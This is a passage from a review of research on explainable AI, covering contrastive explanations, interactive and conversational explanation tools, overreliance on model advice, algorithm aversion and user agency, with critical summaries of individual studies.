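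Contrastive explanations are more promising for detecting unfair decisions. In one study that Warren and colleagues review, explanations of how an input would have to change to get a different output helped people spot unfair treatment in individual cases better than other kinds of explanation did.

### Predicting the foil

When there are many options, as when a doctor chooses between treatments, a system can't easily tell which alternative (the "foil") a user has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts what a typical person would choose, without asking the user, and explains why the AI's suggestion is better.

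They tested this on a task in which people pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The same formula scores each exercise for the AI and for the typical person, but with different weights:

score = *w* · *g*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the person, *y* is the exercise, *g* measures how well the two match on intensity, goals and preferences, and *w* gives the weight of each of these aspects. The method has five steps:

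1. Fit one set of weights to the choices of an exercise expert, and another to the choices of laypeople. The lay weights came from 20 people who made 100 choices in total without help.
2. Score all seven exercises with the expert weights. The one with the highest score is the AI's suggestion, which is the fact.
3. Score them again with the lay weights. The highest-scoring exercise other than the AI's suggestion is the foil.
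4. Compare the fact and the foil on each aspect, using the expert weights, to find where each one is better.
5. Have a language model, GPT-4, turn these differences into a short text and add any background knowledge the reader needs.

Natalie, one of the fictional people, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, but the predicted human choice is resistance training. The table uses invented numbers and only two aspects to show how this could happen. The expert weights are 2 for muscle and 2 for flexibility, and the lay weights are 3 for muscle and 1 for flexibility.

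| Exercise | Muscle | Flexibility | Score with expert weights | Score with lay weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates | 0.5 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Resistance training | 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Resistance training scores 1 point higher for muscle in the expert weights, and pilates scores 2 points higher for flexibility. The contrastive explanation is therefore that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates suits Natalie better because it also makes her more flexible. A plain explanation would list every advantage of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and can be done indoors, without mentioning resistance training.

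The foil predictions were only moderately accurate. The lay weights were 69% accurate at predicting which of two exercises a person would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting someone's favourite out of seven is harder, so many participants probably saw a foil that they would not have chosen. The interface presented the foil as the choice of "many people", which could be true whether or not the participant would have chosen it.

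### Better decisions after the AI is gone

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and analysed the results of 628. Participants chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 more with one of five kinds of support, and finally for another five without help. A simulated AI gave the right suggestion in 10 of the middle 14 cases.

One group saw plain reasons for the AI's suggestion. A second saw the suggestion contrasted with the predicted human choice, and a third saw it contrasted with a randomly selected exercise. A fourth made their own choice first and then saw it contrasted with the AI's, or saw plain reasons if the two matched. The last group had no AI. The table shows the share of correct choices, adjusted for how well participants did at the start.

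| Support | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with predicted human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with participant's own choice | 57% | 43% |
| Contrast with random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Plain reasons | 58% | 39% |
| No AI | 31% | 32% |

People who had seen the contrast with a predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than people who had seen plain reasons. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.60), or an average of 0.4 more correct answers out of five. The gain was modest, but participants made it in a short session in which they still had the AI's suggestions. Plain reasons did not lead to significantly better results than having no AI.

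The comparisons with the no-AI group are somewhat less reliable than those between the other groups, because the researchers excluded people with accuracy below 20% only from the groups with AI support. This probably made AI support look better than it was. It should matter less for the comparison between contrastive and plain explanations, since the rule applied to both groups.

With support, the difference in accuracy between the predicted contrast and plain reasons was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that contrast improves skills "without sacrificing decision accuracy". This is a little too strong, because the interval for the standardised difference ran from −0.39 to 0.10, which includes a loss about as large as the later gain. A small loss might be worth accepting for someone who will make many such decisions alone, but probably not for someone making a single important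 decision.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance either. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw the predicted contrast or plain reasons. Across all the groups with AI support, people chose correctly in 14% of these cases, compared with 29% for people without AI.

The experiment's design made these mistakes hard to catch. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the foil was their second most likely choice. Both options were wrong, and the explanation supported one of them. Contrast might reduce overreliance if the foil were the right answer, but the experiment did not include such cases.

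Participants in this experiment learned about exercise rather than about the AI. In many jobs, that is more valuable than the benefit van der Waa and Warren tested for. The final test came right after the session, so it is unknown whether the gain lasts. The experiment also does not show that experts would learn in the same way. But Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which clinicians said they wanted a system to explain why its suggestion differed from the standard treatment. In medicine, established guidelines could therefore supply the foil, and the system would not need to predict it.

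### Software agents that explain their actions

Winikoff tested how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full explanations, which give every reason for an action. The test compared the two kinds for every action and every valid foil of 1,000 randomly generated agents like the coffee-fetching one. Once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same however long the full ones became. Contrast could therefore be most useful for complicated agents, whose full explanations would be too long to read.

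Winikoff then tested full and contrastive explanations on people, keeping 104 of 161 responses after removing careless or inconsistent ones. Participants read about three actions by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds for each action and said which they preferred.

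| Action | Contrastive explanation | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes the ingredients by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery heads for a charging station | It is not at the station yet | Full |
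| Drone hands supplies to a rescuer | It has reached the rescuer with the supplies, and has not delivered them yet | No significant preference |
| Drone heads for the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | No significant preference |

The two groups that saw explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or amount of detail. But people who saw contrastive explanations trusted both agents significantly more than people who saw full ones. The size of this difference is slightly unclear because the paper gives the median trust ratings for full explanations in two places, with the robot's and the drone's ratings swapped. On a five-point scale, it was either half a point for both agents, or a third of a point for the robot and two thirds for the drone.

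Winikoff also reports better self-assessed understanding and more confidence that the agent had done the right thing, but the evidence for both is weaker than the evidence on trust. Self-assessed understanding was significantly higher for only one of the six actions, mixing by hand (*p* = 0.041). Six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time even if contrast had no effect. The study did not test understanding objectively. Confidence was significantly higher for two actions, both by the robot.

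People who saw no explanation trusted the agents about as much as people who saw contrastive explanations. Their median ratings were slightly, but not significantly, higher than those of people who saw full explanations. They were also significantly more confident than people who saw full explanations that the agent had acted correctly in flipping the pancake and heading for the charging station. Contrastive explanations may therefore have only avoided the harm that full explanations did, rather than raising trust.

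Winikoff suspects that explanations lower trust when they are too long or complex, and the explanations used in the experiment support this. The full explanation for mixing by hand included the robot's goal of making pancakes, which every participant already knew. The contrastive version left this out and mentioned only the missing mixer. A designer could have made the same cut without a foil, by omitting what the reader already knows. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of a shorter, more relevant text.

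More trust was appropriate here because the agents always acted sensibly. An agent that made mistakes would be a better test, because van der Waa's participants also followed advice more readily when they saw contrastive explanations. A third of that advice was wrong.

### Why people often prefer plain reasons

The main objection to contrastive explanations is that people often rate them below plain reasons. Ramon and colleagues' respondents preferred feature rankings to counterfactuals for advertisements and approved loans. Herm and colleagues' participants rated "why" explanations above "why not" explanations, and Winikoff's participants preferred the full explanation for two of the six actions.

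Not all the ratings fit this pattern. Warren's participants were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and Buçinca's felt about as competent with a predicted contrast as with plain reasons. The studies' methods may partly explain the difference. Ramon, Herm and Winikoff asked people to judge different explanations of the same output, while Warren and Buçinca asked people about the kind they had been working with. Someone who sees a longer and a shorter explanation together can tell that the shorter one leaves something out.

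Ramon and colleagues' results only partly support one possible defense of contrastive explanations, which is that they help most after an unwelcome outcome, when people want to know what would have prevented it. For refused loans, counterfactuals were no longer clearly behind, but they were not ahead either. Warren and colleagues also cite research in which people who reflected on an imagined bad event came up with twice as many causes as counterfactuals, so even after bad news, people seem to think first about why it happened.

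A little evidence suggests that contrast is useful when something goes wrong. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues (2021), in which contrastive explanations made people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss, but did not significantly improve understanding compared with plain "why" explanations. None of these experiments compared the benefits of contrast after good and bad outcomes, so they cannot show that it helps most after bad ones.

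Another reply is that people disliked contrastive explanations because the foil was wrong. Winikoff suggests this for the pancake, where the foil was flipping it by throwing it in the air. The explanation therefore mentioned the spatula but not that the first side was ready, so it didn't help participants who were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. The drone's explanation has a similar problem. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, so people probably wanted to know why it was leaving to recharge. But the foil was charging on the spot, so the explanation left out the low battery.

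These accounts of two bad explanations are convincing, but they don't explain the general pattern. People preferred other formats for approved loans, even though a loan decision has an obvious foil. Buçinca and colleagues tested the effect of the foil directly, and participants rated their experience about the same with a random foil as with a predicted one. They learned more with the predicted foil, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.09). A random exercise was often a reasonable choice, which may have made the difference smaller than it would be in medicine, where a random treatment could be absurd.

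People learned no more when the system used their own choice as the foil than when it used a predicted choice, and they felt less competent and less connected to the AI. If the right foil were all that mattered, they should have learned most when it used their own choice. Having the AI criticise a decision they had already made may have been unpleasant enough to outweigh the benefit of the better foil. The importance of the foil is plausible but still unproven.

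The data best support the reply that people don't necessarily learn more from explanations they prefer. Among Buçinca's participants who had AI support, learning was unrelated to how competent they felt (*r* = 0.01), and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less (*r* = −0.09). People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, followed its wrong suggestions more often (*r* = 0.22). Comparing groups also supports this reply, since the predicted contrast taught people more than plain reasons did without making them feel more competent. Van der Waa's participants were no better at judging their own understanding.

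This reply weakens the objection, but it also weakens part of the case for contrast. If ratings don't show how much people learn from an explanation, high ratings for contrastive explanations aren't evidence that people learn much from them. Warren's participants preferred counterfactuals but learned no more from them than from causal explanations. Among these experiments, only Buçinca's found that people learned more from contrast than from plain reasons, and only when the explanation addressed a mistake people were likely to make.

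## Interactive explanations

An interactive explanation lets the user specify the foil, which the system would otherwise have to guess and would often get wrong. An applicant who hoped for a smaller loan can ask about that loan, and one with some savings can find out how much debt to pay off.

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 studies of people using interactive explanations and sorts the techniques into three groups by their role in the cognitive process of explanation. The table describes a typical tool from each group.

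| Group | What the user does | What the system computes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Picks an explanation, a feature or a level of detail | Often nothing new, because the explanations are ready in advance | The part the user picked |
| Mutable | Changes an input, or a setting of the explanation method | The model's output for the new input, or a new explanation | The new output or explanation |
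| Dialogic | Asks a question | Whichever explanation method suits the question | An answer, and the chance to ask another question |

A single session can involve all three. In an example from *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), a user of a program that labels pictures as dogs or fish asks for an explanation and gets one from LIME. To check it, the user removes the background from the picture, resubmits it and looks at the new explanation.

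Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations seemed more useful to people and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but took longer. Studies had conflicting results on cognitive load and overconfidence.

It is less clear why interaction helps. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, point out that many studies gave the interactive group access to more information, because each change a user made could reveal something new about the model. The extra information may have helped more than having control did.

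Most explanation interfaces offer little interaction. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, surveyed 53 publications that involved users, all published no later than May 2022. Only 24 had an interactive interface. In 17 of these, users could only give commands, such as clicking a button, and in two they could hold a conversation.

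### Choosing what to see

The simplest interactive tool is a dashboard with a tab for each type of explanation. The refused applicant might open only the counterfactual tab. Tabs keep each screen short without removing any information, and designers offer several levels of detail for the same reason.

Selecting relevant features may increase users' satisfaction more than their understanding. Kölmel and colleagues cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues (2022) in which an interactive display of the features relevant to an insurance decision raised satisfaction but did not improve objective understanding.

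Users of a dashboard must also know which explanation answers their question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three explanations, first separately and then together: a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) chart, which shows how the model's output for one person would change as a single feature varies.

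All nine participants used the ICE curves to judge which features had mattered most, typically by picking the steepest curve. This is a mistake. In the loan model, missed payments have the steepest line, at 10 points per payment, but they contributed less than any other feature to the difference between this applicant and the average one.

The attribution on the dashboard gave the right answer, but participants did not reliably use it to correct their mistakes. They tended to settle on a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the attribution seemed to agree, and concluded that reading importance from the curves was valid. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they show that access to more explanations can reinforce a mistaken belief.

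### Changing the input

A what-if tool lets the user edit the input, then runs the model again and shows the result. For example, the refused applicant could enter two smaller debt amounts and see the model's decision for each.

| Debt | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (actual) | 60 − 36 + 8 − 10 | 22 | Refused |
| 8 | 60 − 24 + 8 − 10 | 34 | Refused |
| 6 | 60 − 18 + 8 − 10 | 40 | Approved |

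The applicant now knows that paying off 6,000 would be enough and paying off 4,000 would not. If the tool shows scores, they can also work out that each 1,000 of debt lowers the score by 3 points, at least for debts between 6,000 and 12,000. If it shows only decisions, they know that the limit is between 6,000 and 8,000, and a third query with a debt of 7,000 would show that this is still too much.

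The two queries don't show how income, years in the job or missed payments affect the score. A bank that ignored all three and used the formula 58 − 3 × debt would have given the same scores in every row of the table. But someone with the same record except for an income of 50 would score 62 under the real formula and 22 under this one.

If the applicant knew that the model was a weighted sum, they could work out the rest of the formula with one query for each of the other three features. Users of an opaque model can't assume this, because the effect of debt might depend on income. With the ranges used earlier, the loan model has 69,564 possible inputs, and a user will try only a few. An ICE chart for debt shows the model's output for every debt value, but only for this applicant and with the other features unchanged.

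Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested interactive explanations in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019). Their 199 participants used different interfaces to understand a university admissions algorithm. In the interactive version, they could make changes and see the resulting predictions. According to Kölmel and colleagues, interaction improved both objective and self-reported understanding, but participants took longer.

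Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, object that Cheng and colleagues did not measure what participants would have guessed before seeing any explanation, so some of the apparent understanding may have been intuition. This is a fair objection to the scores themselves, but it matters less for the comparison between interfaces, since intuition should help both groups. Cheng and colleagues also used unnamed attributes so that participants could not rely on what they already believed about admissions.

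Interactive explanations may work better because they give people more information. Someone who tries ten applications sees ten decisions that a reader of a fixed explanation may never see. A what-if tool provides both the interaction and the extra information, but the recommendation depends on which one causes the improvement. If it is the information, a longer static explanation with well-chosen examples might work equally well and take less time.

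Better understanding of a model also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Kölmel and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) in which people with interactive explanations did not outperform the AI on its own, though they rated the AI's help as more useful for some models. This is possibly because users choose what to test and may test only what they already suspect. An applicant who blames debt will vary the debt, see the decision change and feel proven right, without discovering that a higher income would have changed it too.

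### Changing how the explanation is generated

Users can also control the method that produces an explanation. Kölmel and colleagues tested whether this control helps when everyone has access to the same information. They gave 64 students, all from technical or engineering courses, 30 minutes to work out which of five features affected a model's output. The features had letters instead of names, and only three had an effect.

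Participants could pick any of ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. Each feature had a slider that controlled how readily the search would change it, or could exclude it altogether. One group had fixed settings, one had settings that the system varied at random, and one moved the sliders themselves.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
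|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

People who controlled the settings explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings but understood the model no better. They were significantly more frustrated than either of the other groups and rated their own understanding significantly lower than people with fixed settings did. Speckmann and colleagues recommend both interaction and limited complexity, but in this study the sliders made the explanations take more effort to use.

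Each group had only about 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also had no reason to prefer one setting to another, since they neither knew nor cared whether feature A was easy to change. A real applicant who can't earn more would get a more useful counterfactual by excluding income. Kölmel and colleagues cite an experiment by Suffian and colleagues (2025) in which counterfactuals that incorporated users' feedback led to better objective understanding, satisfaction and trust than counterfactuals without it.

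Kölmel and colleagues suggest starting with sensible defaults and telling users what they could learn from each adjustment. This seems a reasonable compromise, but they have not tested it.

### Turning a question into a calculation

Dashboards and sliders require users to learn how a tool works, while a conversational system lets them ask questions in their own words. In interviews for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 22 of 26 practitioners said that being able to ask custom questions was important for improving explanations.

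A conversational system usually needs three steps to answer a question such as "What if I paid off 4,000 of my debt?":

1. A language model works out what the user wants to know, picks a matching operation from a fixed list and fills in the details. Here it picks the what-if operation and sets debt to 8.
2. Ordinary code runs that operation on the model being explained, and gets a score of 34.
3. The system puts the result into words: the bank would still refuse the loan.

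The table shows how other questions would work for the loan model. The pairings of questions and methods come from Mindlin and colleagues and from the loan experiment by He and colleagues.

| Question | Operation | Details to fill in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What affected my score most? | Feature attribution, such as SHAP or LIME | None | Years in the job (−12), then income (−10) |
| What would get me the loan? | Counterfactual search, such as DiCE | Desired output: approval | An income of 39, or a debt of 6 |
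| What guarantees the same decision? | Anchors | None | The current income, debt and years in the job |
| How does debt affect applicants in general? | Partial dependence plot, which averages the model's output over many cases | Feature: debt | A line that falls by 3 points per 1,000 |

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues presented in 2023, is an early example. It used a language model trained specifically to match questions to operations and produced its answers from templates. Its creators tried it on models that predicted diabetes, rearrest and loan default. He and colleagues report that most participants preferred it and performed better with it, but Mindlin and colleagues object that its evaluation did not rigorously test whether it improved users' understanding.

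Adapting TalkToModel to a new dataset took a lot of work. Mindlin and colleagues estimated that they would have to process around 40,000 phrases, so they gave users a list of fixed questions instead. General-purpose language models have removed most of this work, because they can interpret questions and choose operations without special training. Examples include a system that He and colleagues built with GPT-4 and a more recent one by Xuan and colleagues.

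### Learning from a dialogue

A good conversation can help people understand an explanation they would otherwise misread. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, showed 120 people how three image classifiers had labelled five pictures. The classifiers gave identical labels, but their explanations highlighted different parts of the pictures. Participants had to use the explanations to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures.

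Half of the participants then asked questions in an online chat, and the other half spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations. When they repeated the task, the people who had chatted chose better than before. They also reported better comprehension, more acceptance of the explanations and more trust in them. Reading produced none of these improvements and even lowered acceptance.

Participants thought they were chatting with an AI, but a human expert wrote the replies. The experiment therefore shows the value of expert answers to follow-up questions, but not that any particular system can provide them. A current language model could probably explain how a heat map works about as well as the expert did, but this needs to be tested separately.

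Mindlin and colleagues used an actual system and measured objective understanding. Their 200 lay participants learned about a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. The other got a written report with all the answers, in the same order as the questions. Everyone predicted the model's outputs for the same people before and after the learning phase, which accounted for differences in intuition.

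The people who chose which questions to ask predicted the model's behavior significantly better afterwards (*p* < 0.004). This is strong evidence for interaction, because the report contained all the same answers, so extra information can't explain the difference. However, participants could not type their own questions. They may have benefited from reading one answer at a time or from skipping answers they didn't need, and a dashboard could offer both.

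### Relying on a model after a dialogue

The experiment by He and colleagues is less encouraging, because it tested decisions. Its main result was that, across four interfaces, explanations made people follow the model more without making them significantly more accurate. One interface was a dashboard with five types of explanation. Two were scripted chats in which people clicked on questions, and one of these also compared the model's reasons with the features the participant had considered most important. The fourth was the GPT-4 chat, where people could type anything.

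The last two columns of the table cover cases where the participant and the model initially disagreed.

| Interface | Average time | Final accuracy | Switched to the model's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 minutes | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 52 minutes | 67% | 60% | 23% |
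| Scripted chat with participant's reasons | 45 minutes | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 minutes | 63% | 48% | 11% |

People with the GPT-4 chat spent almost three times as long as people without explanations but were about as accurate. They were also significantly less likely than dashboard users to keep a correct answer when the model was wrong. Overall, people in the four groups with explanations switched to the model's answer in 57% or 58% of disagreements. The chat therefore doesn't seem to have made people more willing to switch, but its users were worse at choosing when to do so.

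The tests found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the conversational interface and the dashboard, although the paper's abstract reports that both were higher with the conversational interface. The only significant difference in objective understanding was that users of the GPT-4 chat were worse than every other group with explanations at naming the model's most important features.

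He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. Their data fit this idea, but the study didn't test it directly. The GPT-4 group was a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so its results need to be replicated. Some of the extra time came from the design, which required people to view at least two explanations in each conversation.

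Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model might not help, because the loan model in the experiment was wrong 30% of the time however well the chat explained it. A newer model would write better answers, but clearer and more persuasive answers could make the loan model's mistakes harder to reject.

### Saying what an explanation cannot answer

A conversational system can answer a question correctly without correcting the user's misunderstanding. Xuan and colleagues saw this when they gave their nine interviewees a chatbot that matched questions to explanations. One participant had assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, and still thought so after reading the attribution. The chatbot had answered the question of which features were most important, but had not mentioned that the counterfactual could not answer it.

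Xuan and colleagues therefore designed Explanation Navigator, a system that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer each question. It uses a written description of each method's purpose, how it works and what people wrongly infer from it. If the explanation can answer the question, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system shows why it can't, then presents one that can. This applies the group's earlier proposal to pair explanations.

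They tested it with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or ICE charts. One group had no chatbot, one had a chatbot that only stated what the explanation could not show, and one had the full system. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered questions about two new applicants without help. The table shows how often they recognised that the explanation did not contain the answer.

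| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot states the limits | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| ICE chart | 16% | 34% | 61% |

All the differences within each row were significant. Stating the limits helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped more. People with the full system also did about 13 percentage points better than people with no chatbot on questions that the explanation did answer, which suggests that they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

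The people with chatbots spent five or six minutes longer on the study than those without one and got practice at asking questions, so the comparison between them is uneven. The full system's advantage over the chatbot that only stated limits is more convincing, because those two groups took about the same time. Xuan and colleagues did not test a chatbot that only matched questions to explanations, so the evidence that such a chatbot is not enough comes from the nine interviews.

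Users often seem to need this kind of help. A language model classified 77.5% of participants' questions as unanswerable from the explanation on the screen. Participants found the full system more useful than the one that only stated limits. The study did not test whether the full system helped them make better decisions or notice when the credit model was wrong.

### Fluent answers that do not match the model

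A conversational answer can sound convincing without describing what the model did. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, give the example of David, who tells a travel assistant that he is on a budget, likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. When he asks why it recommended a destination, the assistant mentions the child and David's love of the outdoors. He can't tell whether these details influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant only cited them afterwards to justify it. The example illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often it occurs.

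Xuan and colleagues' system reduces this risk by using code to calculate every value and draw every chart. The language model only chooses the method and describes the result. The system also gives the model written descriptions of the methods, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge of what an ICE chart shows.

The language model can still make mistakes in both of its tasks. It could run an attribution when the applicant wanted a counterfactual, or it could receive the correct contribution of +9 for debt and write that the debt counted against the applicant. Fixed questions with fixed answers, like those Mindlin and colleagues used, prevent both mistakes but keep users from asking anything unexpected. A less restrictive option is to show the operation and its raw result next to the text, so a user or an auditor can check the text against them.

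Users can also test an explanation with a what-if query. If a chatbot tells the refused applicant that the bank turned them down because of the missed payment, the applicant can set missed payments to zero. The score rises only to 32, so the bank would still refuse, and the missed payment can't have been decisive on its own. David could start a new conversation without mentioning the child and see whether the recommendation changes. He would need to repeat this a few times because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

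He and colleagues suggest designing the conversation to reveal a system's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and to help users judge whether to trust its advice. Checking the wording of explanations can't do this, because an accurate account of how a model reached its output doesn't tell the user whether the output is right. In the researchers' experiment, the explanations came from standard methods that ran on the actual loan model, and people still accepted its wrong answers more often.

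## Giving users a sense of agency

The recommendation to give users a sense of agency does not specify what they should feel in control of, and there are at least four possibilities. The refused applicant, for example, can question a chatbot about the decision and still have no way to change it.

### Four kinds of control

| What the user controls | Example from the bank | What this takes besides an explanation |
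|---|---|---|
| Which explanation appears | The applicant opens the counterfactual instead of the attribution | Nothing |
| The model's output | A loan officer raises an applicant's score from 36 to 40 | Permission to adjust or overrule the model |
| The model itself | An officer reports that the formula penalises short time in the job too heavily, and the bank changes it | Someone who acts on corrections |
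| The user's own future outcome | The applicant pays off 6,000 of debt and reapplies | The money, and a bank that still uses the same formula |

Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, list four things that determine how much control a person has: whether relevant actions exist, how they affect the outcome, whether the person can predict their effects, and whether the person can trace an outcome to its cause. Explanations help with predicting and tracing, but they can't by themselves create an action or make it effective, which is why some counterfactual explanations describe changes that nobody can make.

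Adenuga and Dodge call explanation one of several possible first steps towards agency. They also point out that researchers have no direct measure of how much control the users of an explanation system actually have. Questionnaires measure only how much control users think they have.

### Algorithm aversion

Speckmann and colleagues cite two reviews for this recommendation. One of them, Burton, Stein and Jensen's *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020), is about people's reluctance to use algorithms that are imperfect but better than human forecasters.

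Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named people's reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This claim may be compatible with Dietvorst's findings of aversion, because most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance.

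Burton and colleagues reviewed 61 articles from 1950 to 2018 and grouped the proposed causes of algorithm aversion, and solutions to it, into five themes: expectations and expertise, decision autonomy, incentives, cognitive compatibility, and divergent ideas of what is rational. Agency belongs mainly under decision autonomy. They stress that the themes depend on one another and conclude that solving the problem will take a new research programme that combines the existing theories. They do not conclude that giving users control makes them accept algorithms. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) also list a desire for agency as one of several causes, along with a negative moral or emotional reaction to judgment by algorithms.

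### Adjusting a forecast

The best-known evidence for giving users control comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Participants predicted real high-school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test from nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model was available, and the researchers told everyone that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

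Before starting, most participants had to choose whether to rely on the model or only on themselves. Participants differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. The first study took place in a university laboratory with 288 people, and the second online with 816.

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
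| First | Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| First | Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts chose the model far more often and made more accurate forecasts as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Participants who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by only 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily more.

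A third study, with 818 people online, tested whether this would last once people had seen the model make mistakes. Participants made ten forecasts with an assigned method, learned how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied with the process. They were also more likely to choose the model without any adjustments for the second round (30%, compared with 12% of those who had no control). But this difference may have arisen because people without control made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no feedback showing how inaccurate their own judgement was.

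| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows was not significant. Giving people control therefore helped by persuading them to use the model, and their adjustments did little to correct its mistakes. People who could make unlimited adjustments did worse.

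These studies did not test explanations. All participants read the same general description of the model, and none saw why it had made a particular forecast. The effect may also not be specific to algorithms. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose an earlier participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

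The results also depend on the model being better than the people who use it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters know something the algorithm does not. A tight limit would prevent such adjustments. Suppose the bank lets its loan officers adjust scores by up to 10 points, so that they can change the decision for any applicant who scores between 30 and 49. With a limit of 2 points, they can change it only for scores between 38 and 41. If officers respond as Dietvorst's participants did, they will be almost as willing to accept the tighter limit, though it lets them change far fewer decisions. Neither limit lets an officer change the decision for the applicant with a score of 22, even if the officer knows that the bank has made a mistake.

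### A prototype that offers a choice of explanations

Speckmann and colleagues apply the recommendation to explanations themselves. Their prototype, IXAII, combines LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE in one interface. Users can pick a view for one of the five audiences that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish. The researchers derived nine design features from the literature:

1. An overview of the current inputs and their possible ranges.
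2. An overview of all possible outputs.
3. Typical inputs for each output.
4. Answers to "why", "why not", "what if" and "when" questions, and information about the model's certainty.
5. A way to switch between these types of explanation.
6. A guide to the types.
7. Several formats, including text, formal rules, tables and charts.
8. A way to switch between formats.
9. A recommended view for each audience.

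The fifth and eighth features give users the most direct control, though only over the explanation. The "what if" answers let users try other inputs, but they can't overrule or correct the model.

Speckmann and colleagues evaluated the prototype by interviewing three experts with doctorates in information systems and four lay users with at most a year of machine-learning experience. Each online interview lasted one to two hours. The overall impression was very positive. One lay user with no prior knowledge could answer most of the exercise questions without help, and another found the guide and the plain names for the explanation types easy to follow. One expert thought lay users would need more context, and two wanted more ways for developers to explore the data.

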